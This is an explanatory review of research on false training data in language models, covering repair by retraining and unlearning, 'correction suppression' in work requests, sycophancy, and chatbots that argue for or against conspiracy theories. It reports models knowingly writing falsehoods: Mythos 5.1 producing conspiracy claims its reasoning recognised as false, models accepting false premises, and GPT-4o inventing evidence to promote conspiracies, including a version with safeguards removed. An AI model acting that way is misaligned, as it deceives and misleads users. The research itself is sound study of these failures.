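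The protection should weaken if developers use the pairs in continued pretraining, where the loss normally covers the claim as well as the correction. Even in fine-tuning, a correction often restates the claim to deny it, so the model still gets a little practice at writing the claim.

Most importantly, the training covers only cases where someone presents a claim and the model responds. A user who asks for a dramatic article about the Apollo missions hasn't made a claim for the model to correct. Raza and colleagues mainly measure success by whether the model rejects false claims, which doesn't show whether an immunized model is less likely to repeat falsehoods in such an article.

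## Can later training on the truth undo false training?

Training a model on true statements restores its direct answers, but the model may still fail at tasks that depend on the same facts. In one experiment, corrected models almost always preferred the right capital city to a false one, yet did no better than chance in a game that required knowing the capital. That result comes from one small model, so it shows that this failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

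Developers need to know this because they may find false claims in the training data only after training the model, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive.

### From an answer to a decision

In most experiments on false training, including the cheetah experiment by Churina and colleagues, researchers question the model directly about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested whether the model used the altered fact in a decision. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then tested the models in a game called Guess the Capital, which never appeared in the training text.

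The board has eight city cards, which include the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program has to pick the capital. It puts seven yes-or-no questions to the model, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and the model never sees the whole board. Suppose the country is France and the cards are Paris, Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Lisbon, Vienna, Athens and Warsaw:

| Is the capital one of these? | Answer if it is Paris | Answer if it is Berlin | A mixture |
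|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paris, Rome, Lisbon, Athens | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Berlin, Rome, Vienna, Athens | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Paris, Berlin, Lisbon, Vienna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Madrid, Lisbon, Vienna, Athens | No | No | No |
| 5. Paris, Rome, Madrid, Vienna | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Berlin, Rome, Madrid, Lisbon | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Athens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each card has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ on exactly four questions, so a single wrong answer doesn't change which card the program picks. The patterns for Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the model answers three of these as though the capital were Berlin, and gets the others right, the program picks Berlin.

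In the last column, the model has followed Berlin on questions 1 and 2 only. Its answers are now two away from each of the patterns for Paris, Berlin and Vienna. The program breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer, so it might pick Vienna, a city that nobody trained the model to connect with France. The program's rule never changes, so its picks can change only if the model's answers change.

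Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each target country, and trained matched controls on the same number of extra true statements. The table shows five of the eight models, and each figure averages five training runs.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game, after truthful and false training | True capital picked in the game, after truthful and false training |
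|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |

All eight models favored the false capital in 95.8–100% of the direct tests, but the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. This gap exists partly because the game tolerates single errors. Even on one question that separated the two capitals, though, the smallest model favored the false capital on only 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained versions. Much of the gap therefore appears as soon as the model has to judge a list of cities instead of completing a sentence.

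One reason may be that the training was so narrow. The false statements about capitals were short sentences in five fixed forms, whereas Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs with thousands of varied documents, and their models used the claims in many tasks. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes the same weakness in fine-tuning generally, where a model can state a newly learned fact but often fails to use it as a step towards another answer.

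A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 such boards for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In these cases, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's preference for the truth had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale where zero is indifference, a change that would not show up in a test that records only which answer the model prefers.

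Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but the false capital's share of answers rose by only 10. The other extra errors went to unrelated cards, as with Vienna in the example.

When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to say that Spain's capital is Beijing, its score on the general exam MMLU fell by 4.4 points. A control copy trained on the correct capital lost 4.1 points, so nearly all of the first model's loss came from the narrow training rather than the falsehood.

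### Leaving the falsehoods out

The easiest repair is to keep training the model without the false statements. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, training it for 2,048 more steps on geography text that didn't mention the affected countries. The model began its answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 after it.

The training loss helps explain why the falsehoods stayed. If none of the new text is about the capital of France, nothing in the loss specifically pushes the model towards Paris. Likewise, removing hoax pages from the next batch of data will not by itself remove what the model has already learned from them.

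Training on true statements corrected the models' answers. In single runs, Llama and Gemma still gave false capitals for 11 and 12 of 12 countries, respectively, after training on fresh, unrelated text, but both gave the true capital for all 12 after training on the true statements. Neither returned to the false capitals on 48 further prompts after another 512,000 tokens of text that didn't mention those countries.

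### When the answer recovers and the decision does not

The main repair experiment used the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each of three runs, Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about a different set of 11 capitals with a false one, giving each country the capital of another country in the set. They then trained the model for 2,048 steps on the true statements. They also gave a truthfully trained copy the same extra training.

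After correction, the falsely trained models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the program picked the true capital on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. It picked the true capital on 88.4% of boards with the truthfully trained copies.

The falsely trained models lost their ability to answer the game's questions during the later training on true statements. Before that correction, they had learned to name the wrong capitals but kept most of this ability, with accuracy in the game between 81.1% and 93.5%.

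To check that extra training alone was not to blame, Tian and Rizoiu compared correction with the same amount of training on text that left the target countries out. If $G$ is accuracy in the game, $P$ marks the falsely trained models and $A$ the truthfully trained ones, the extra effect of correction on the falsely trained models is

$$\Delta = (G_P^{\text{correction}} - G_P^{\text{omission}}) - (G_A^{\text{correction}} - G_A^{\text{omission}}).$$

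In the three runs, $\Delta$ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. The harm therefore depended on the model learning the false capitals first and then the true ones.

The errors don't look like a surviving belief in the falsehood. The three runs covered 825 boards, and on 696 the model answered every direct question about the country correctly while the program still picked the wrong card. But the program picked the false capital on only 25 boards, when random picking would have chosen it on about 103. The model answered "true" to about half of the game's questions whether or not that was correct. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that believing either one would have led to the right answer, its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected truthful copies.

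Nobody has established why this happened. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* suggests that fine-tuning lets a model state a fact but not use it, which could explain why the restored capitals didn't help in the game. But that doesn't explain why the models had played well before the correction. Another possibility is that changing the capitals damaged related knowledge. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating one fact can cause errors on connected facts up to five links away that the model previously got right, and these models had their capitals changed twice.

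Most of the ability survived correction when the false statements had been added beside true ones instead of replacing them. Correction brought the direct preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In some runs the falsely trained model ended up ahead of the truthful copy. The false training still had some influence after correction. When told to use the false capital, the corrected falsely trained models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected truthful copies.

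Ordinary web text about a famous conspiracy theory is closer to this second version, so the collapse may be less likely for such a theory than for an obscure rumour that nobody has answered. This is a guess based on two experiments that also differed in other ways.

The evidence for the collapse is narrow. Tian and Rizoiu tried to test three models on three kinds of fact, but in six of the nine combinations the model played the game too poorly to continue, even before false training. Of the other three, only Qwen with capitals had truthful copies that stayed competent throughout. Llama's direct answers also recovered, but its truthful copies lost the ability to play the game too, so that loss can't be attributed to the false training. The reliable result thus comes from three runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in popular chatbots. Judging groups of capitals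 is also an unusual task.

### Other repairs

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular documents from a finished model. It needs a list of the false documents but not the correct facts. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 44.5% in the version with the most unrelated material mixed into the passages.

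They then compared several unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of the false passages without limit. It reduced accuracy further, to 38.0%, because the model often replaced one wrong answer with another. Negative preference optimisation also lowers the passages' probability, but its effect weakens as they become improbable. It raised accuracy to 63.9%, almost the original level, without any documents stating the correct facts.

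The true answers must still have been recoverable from the model, which fits the partial recovery that Churina and colleagues achieved by copying activations. Unlearning worked best on properties the model had originally answered well, such as citizenship, and poorly on causes of death and awards. In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues put the names of five of the people into unrelated Wikipedia passages, for example by replacing every "John" with "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on questions about those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. The tests covered only direct answers, so they can't show whether a model would use the recovered facts any better than Tian and Rizoiu's models did.

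Training on correct answers can also reduce the wider harm from false training. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. A judge then rated 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to mostly non-medical questions as misaligned, meaning strongly at odds with human values. A short round of training on correct medical answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, while the same number of training steps on ordinary chat lowered it to 14.9%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked just as well as corrections of the original bad answers.

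The model's medical advice was still 10 to 13 points worse than the original model's on a 100-point scale, and Epifano does not establish whether the harmful tendency was gone or only suppressed. A related test supports correcting false text over filtering it. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad advice with correct answers before training, the misaligned share fell to 19.5%, but deleting the same examples left it at 26.8%.

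Correction might also work better if it taught the model to use the truth as well as state it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) puts each new fact in a story that explains it, then trains the model on questions in which the fact is an intermediate step. This made two large models substantially better at using updated facts to answer complex questions. The evidence on this approach is mixed, because *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that another method based on reasoning examples did no better than plain paraphrases on 213 two-step questions. Neither result comes from a model that had first learned a falsehood the way Tian and Rizoiu's models had.

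### The arson story that outlasted its number

Capitals are isolated facts, but misinformation usually comes as a story, so Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, some of whom just received cautions, and had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

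The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The corrected posts were a matched control, and no model was trained on them after the false ones. The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. Each model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings, and ten of the requests didn't mention arson.

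| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the assertions. Corrected posts prevented most of the false arrest claims but didn't teach the models the right number of people charged. Half of those models' answers gave a wrong count, often 14.

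A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording independently and found that the models had learned the number and the story separately. When passages described "arrests for arson", 7 of 12 answers made the arrest claim even if the passages gave the correct figure of 24, and 8 of 12 did if they gave 183. When passages gave 183 but described the people as charged, no answers made the arrest claim, though 5 of 12 repeated the number.

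Tian and Rizoiu also asked for the number of people charged and checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. As training went on, the number of "183" replies from the models trained on false posts fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But their errors on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86, mostly because they now replied "133" instead. Errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts were not the only cause. The final error count was lowest after training on corrected posts, at 48.

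The study covers one claim, with a few dozen answers per condition. The number of arrest claims after false posts varied between runs from 2 to 8 out of 12, but it was always higher than in either control, which never produced more than one per run.

### How far this resembles continued influence

The bushfire results look like human memory in one respect, as Tian and Rizoiu note. People tend to remember the gist of what they read longer than the exact figures. In the warehouse-fire experiments, too, an explanation of events survived correction.

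But continued influence can occur only after a correction, and the bushfire models never received one. The capital models did, but their errors differed from those of Johnson and Seifert's readers, who drew conclusions that fitted the retracted claim about paint and gas. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital and mostly gave answers that fitted neither the false version nor the true one.

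Correction also works differently in people and models. A person can remember the claim, the retraction and the reason for it, but training a model on the truth only makes it more likely to write "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It doesn't mark the earlier claim that the capital is Berlin as withdrawn, or show what else the model should reconsider. In people, a specific rebuttal can entirely remove a newly acquired belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that after people had been persuaded of a conspiracy theory, a specific rebuttal lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the persuasion.

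Models may not connect even explicit retractions with the claims they retract. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models identified only 12–18% of high-profile retracted papers as retracted, although they had probably seen news of those retractions many times in training. The models wrongly flagged just 0.1% of other papers.

### Withdrawing a claim in the prompt

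A prompt that contains both the claim and its withdrawal is a closer parallel to the warehouse story. Putting the right information in the prompt often works well. When Tian and Rizoiu's prompts explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts said there had been arrests for arson.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models can also react too strongly when a user withdraws information. Ten open models had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. B is the right choice, and is still right if the user then withdraws B's priority, because B has the highest score.

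All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They tended to drop a conclusion when just one of the reasons for it was withdrawn, whereas the warehouse readers tended to keep a conclusion after losing the reason for it.

The pattern also appeared in two tests of logical reasoning, but in a test of tracking changing events, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change. When Park and colleagues let the models reason briefly before answering, accuracy on the unchanged candidate choices rose to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped much less, with an average gain of 3.2 points across the four tasks.

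Fine-tuning on both kinds of case worked far better, raising accuracy on answers that should stay the same by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But most of the gain did not carry over to other tasks. Training on the candidate choices improved the same ability on the other three by only 2 to 6 points.

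## Do models fail to correct because they do not know better?

Models often fail to correct claims that they can identify as false. A model that corrects a false claim when someone states it directly may accept the same claim during an ordinary task, such as writing a paragraph of a report. Training on more false text might help where a model lacks knowledge, but it would do little to fix this problem. Lack of knowledge does explain other failures, mainly on claims that are recent or that few people have written about.

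### The same error, alone and inside a task

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, call this failure "correction suppression". They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 short requests, each resting on a false premise such as a wrong date or an invented merger. They reviewed the requests by hand, then gave each one to eight models, alone and inside a work request that added background, a format and an instruction discouraging extra comment. The table shows one premise in both forms.

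| Form | The request | What DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Describe the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008 | A correction, because the car reached customers in 2012 |
| In a work request | The same, for a literature review, in formal academic prose and a typesetting format, with nothing beyond what the user outlined | An account of the car's 2008 debut |

The researchers tried up to ten differently worded work requests for each premise. They defined the suppression rate as

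$$\frac{\text{premises corrected alone but fully accepted in at least one work request}}{\text{premises corrected alone}}.$$

GPT-5.1 corrected 289 premises when they were presented alone, but accepted 259 of those (89.6%) in at least one work request. The 30 it never accepted account for its 10.0% correction rate in context. The last column of the next table comes from a separate run with only one work request per premise.

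| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in context | Suppression rate | Accepted in a single work request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

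The suppression rate overstates how often a user would encounter the problem, because it counts a premise even if the model fails only once in ten tries. A model that accepted 4% of premises on each independent try would accept about a third of them at least once in ten tries. Even so, a single work request led four of the six models to accept between 30% and 60% of the premises, while none of the six fully accepted more than 5% of them when they appeared alone.

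### Is silence a fault when the user asked for it?

Some of the work requests only hinted that the user wanted no commentary, while others said that no disclaimers were needed. The models could have followed these requests by silently writing 2012 or leaving the date out, and the graders would not have counted either as suppression. They failed because they stated the false claim as fact, and someone who plans to paste the text into a paper presumably wants the right date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 counts leaving out facts that the user would clearly find important as misleading. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly treats omitting relevant concerns as a way of endorsing a user's mistake.

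Even when no instruction discouraged comment, four of the models accepted between 10% and 26% of false premises under a 50-word limit. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% of false premises under a 3,000-word limit, which leaves ample room for a correction, and 14.7% with no limit.

Stronger wording had a much larger effect. GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% of premises when the user mildly discouraged extra explanation, 61.0% when the user said there was no need to verify the basics, and 90.0% when the user demanded plain statements without caveats. The requests also differed in other details. A user who explicitly says there is no need to check is partly to blame for the result.

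An invented event is harder to handle than a wrong date. If a user asks for an analysis of the 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which never happened, the model has no correct version to quietly substitute, so it must either object or write fiction. A one-line note outside the requested text would break the instruction but would barely inconvenience the user.

### Signs that the model registers the error

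Chen and colleagues studied 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they stood alone but accepted in a work request. The model's activations on the false words were nearly identical in the two settings, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The claims whose false words the model rated least probable in one setting also tended to be those it rated least probable in the other, with a correlation of 0.96. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both settings and drops the correction later, when it selects a response.

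These measurements are weaker evidence than the model's behaviour. The same words should produce similar activations whether or not the model detects anything wrong with them, and an unusual phrase can be as surprising as a false one. Comparing the false sentences with true versions would help separate these possibilities. But the model had corrected all 134 premises when they stood alone, so it had the knowledge it needed.

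The model's attention may explain why it didn't use that knowledge. In the early layers, it attended about 40% less to the false claim when the claim was part of a work request. In the later layers, it attended at least twice as much to the claim, but by then its activations in the two settings had diverged.

### Two repairs that need no retraining

The researchers used these findings to design two interventions. The first, correction direction steering, computes the average difference between the model's activations for premises alone and for premises in work requests, using 30 separate pairs, and adds it to a middle layer while the model writes. The second, dynamic payload amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the words that attract far more attention in late layers than in early ones, usually the false claim, and strengthens their influence in the final layer.

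The table compares them with telling the model to check facts. The exam is a 233-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-9B, corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, exam | Llama 3.1 8B, corrected | Llama 3.1 8B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction direction steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
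| Dynamic payload amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Steering produced the most corrections in Qwen but lowered its exam score by nearly 17 points. Amplification appeared to raise the exam score, which is hard to explain. The scoring left out answers that ran past the length limit, so the treatments may have been scored on somewhat different questions. Qwen's correction figures also include replies that only expressed doubt. Llama's correction rate started well above zero because the researchers had selected premises that Qwen accepted.

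Both interventions barely increased the running time. However, Chen and colleagues report no test on work requests with true premises, so nobody knows how often the treated models would flag a true premise as false.

### Newer models and conspiracy theories

Chen and colleagues ran their tests between January and March 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication on later models. The closest evidence suggests the problem persists. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for recommendations, where the requests rested on flawed premises. Without being asked to look for flaws, the models detected 52% of them on average, and the best model detected 60%. In a paired comparison, they objected to 49% of flawed requests but only 0.55% of sound ones. These models could therefore object much more often before false alarms became a serious problem.

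MASK, one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 (released in September 2026), checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. When a developer's standing instructions steered it towards conspiracy theories, it wrote that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Anthropic reports that the model's reasoning recognised these claims as false, but that it wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them low in harm. More text about the Moon landings would have taught it nothing, but a stricter policy on when to write such claims would have addressed the failure directly.

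### Sycophancy and instruction tuning

A model may also accept a falsehood out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model knows the claim is false, because a model can also agree out of ignorance. Correction suppression differs from sycophancy because the task triggers it, not the user's opinion.

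Users can sway models without pushing hard. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. Simply stating the wrong answer swayed them 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for an appeal to what other people think. In a medical test with escalating pressure, *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that larger models generally resisted better, though even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

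In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy because people often prefer to hear that they are right. But after instruction tuning, an earlier stage of fine-tuning on sample requests and good replies, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

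Instruction tuning had mixed effects. It made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected (down from 59–78% to 51–61%), but on a test of personal advice it increased flattery and similar behaviour from 41–53% to 75–84%.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, measured more directly how instruction tuning affects models' responses to false claims. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, added a paragraph arguing for a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. When the paragraph came from the user, instruction tuning raised the switching rate in all four open models tested. On one set of questions, the rate rose from 53% to 92% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69% to 85% in Qwen2.5 7B.

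The prompt had told the models to answer "based on the document", so some of this increase may come from following instructions better. When Han and colleagues added that a model should use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate fell by about 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, while the open models' rates hardly changed. In GPT-4o, at least, allowing disagreement was enough to bring out much of the knowledge the model already had.

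### When models stand by their own errors

Models also fail to correct their own errors, though the cause may be different. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer Hillary Clinton, yet say in a separate conversation that she was born in Chicago. They kept only wrong answers that the model's other replies contradicted, then let the model continue writing after the answer. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of these errors on one set of questions and 15% on another. Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B took back between 1.5% and 13%.

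Yang and Jia considered whether the models knew the answer was wrong but did not say so, as Chen and colleagues argue happens in correction suppression, or accepted it as true at that moment. Results from truth probes supported the second explanation. The probes often classified the wrong answers as true, and they were better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. A model can evidently have a fact available when answering one question but fail to use it when answering another.

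Pushing the models' activations towards disbelief made them retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97% of its errors, but only about half of its retractions were justified.

Fine-tuning was more selective. The researchers trained Llama on its own right and wrong answers, each followed by a statement of whether it was correct. On new questions of the same two kinds, the model then retracted 85% and 90% of its wrong answers, and 78% and 90% of its retractions were justified. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often take back their own statements as they work.

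### What more false text could and could not fix

Claim–correction pairs like those Raza and colleagues propose usually present a claim by itself, and GPT-5.1 already corrects 96% of premises in that form, so more of them would mostly train a model on what it can already do. Training would probably be more useful if it put the claims inside work requests, mixed in requests whose details are true, and rewarded replies that get the facts right with minimal interruption. Nobody appears to have tested this on correction suppression. Yang and Jia's results, and the fine-tuning that taught GPT-4o-mini to correct equations before using them, suggest that training can bring out knowledge a model already has.

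Such training could also do harm if the model checks facts badly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking the assumptions behind questions poorly makes a model worse at answering questions in general.

Some models do lack the facts. Han and colleagues used questions that GPT-4 could easily answer, but the four small open models got only 60–81% of them right, even with a list of options. Every model lacks facts about recent events. Claude Mythos 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so it can't have learned about a rumour that began in July. It may also be unable to tell an invented product from a new one. Qwen3.5-9B was most easily misled about nonexistent software versions, accepting 68% of those premises in a work request, compared with 28% of false attributions.

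Local and obscure claims pose a similar problem even when they are old. If only a handful of pages discuss what happened to some ballots in one county, a model may have learned little about it, which leaves the amplification method little to amplify. That method corrected 43% of premises with a wrong detail but only 15% of those about wholly invented events, probably because the model had no stored fact that contradicted them. Models' answers don't always reflect such gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

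To correct claims like these, a model needs an account of what happened, and forum posts repeating the rumour would not supply one. If nobody had written such an account by the time training ended, the model would have to search for one when a user asks.

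## Can a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories also talk them into them?

The same model can do both. In experiments published in 2026, GPT-4o raised people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to argue for them, and lowered it about as much when told to argue against them. When researchers told it to use only accurate claims, it lost most of its ability to promote the theories but little of its ability to debunk them. Nobody had trained these models specifically to debunk, so developers' ordinary training was enough to make both effects possible.

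### How a chatbot changed believers' minds

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they may serve, such as the need to feel certain, in control or unusual. On that view, facts should have little effect on a believer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can fail to address what convinced a particular person.

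They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it at least 50 then had a three-round conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. They instructed the model to argue against the theory with some participants, and included each person's reasons and rating in its prompt. With a control group, the model discussed an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

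Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, belief in the debunking group fell by about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of that group ended below the scale's midpoint of 50, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters of the debunking group still rated their theory at 50 or above.

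The effect showed no sign of fading when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months, unlike the effects of most prebunks and fact-checks. Belief also fell in theories with a strong political following, by 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points, with a margin of error nearly large enough to include zero. Belief in 15 other theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation, fell by about 3 points. Estimates from a statistical model for different kinds of participant gave no indication of a backfire effect.

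The exact figures need some caution because *Science*, the journal that published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent participant screening and stray rows that a code-merging error had added to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, but the fall in belief is still about 20% and still present after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

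### What does the work

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people and found that conversations with an AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought it was human. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the novelty of a patient, apparently neutral machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* goes further and concludes that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

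The content of the replies seems to matter more. *Just the facts*, a follow-up by the team behind the 2024 study, varied the conversation in eight ways among 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Its main conclusion was that the model succeeds by supplying relevant facts and evidence. This agrees with the warehouse-fire experiments, in which a retraction alone corrected people's beliefs much less than one that gave an alternative cause.

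Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, made a similar comparison with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. A conversation about a person's specific claim reduced belief more than just being told the claim was incorrect. Adapting the conversation to the person's values worked no better or worse than adapting it to the information they needed. The model checked the person's claims in both versions, so this doesn't show that an appeal to values can replace facts.

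The approach has also worked on older prejudices. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that belief fell substantially among 1,224 people, this time using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But participants had no time to check the claims during an eight-minute conversation. If a claim persuades people because it is specific and sounds relevant, an invented one might work just as well.

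### The same model on the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. Because participants were undecided, the researchers could randomly assign them to a model arguing for or against the theory. If they had tried to persuade sceptics and dissuade believers, any difference could have come from the people instead of the arguments.

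The model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers instructed it to make the most compelling case it could and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages. A separate AI system with web access checked the model's factual claims, and the researchers counted those that scored below 40 out of 100 as false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove almost all of its safeguards. The second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with a different instruction, which was to use only accurate claims in its arguments.

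| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

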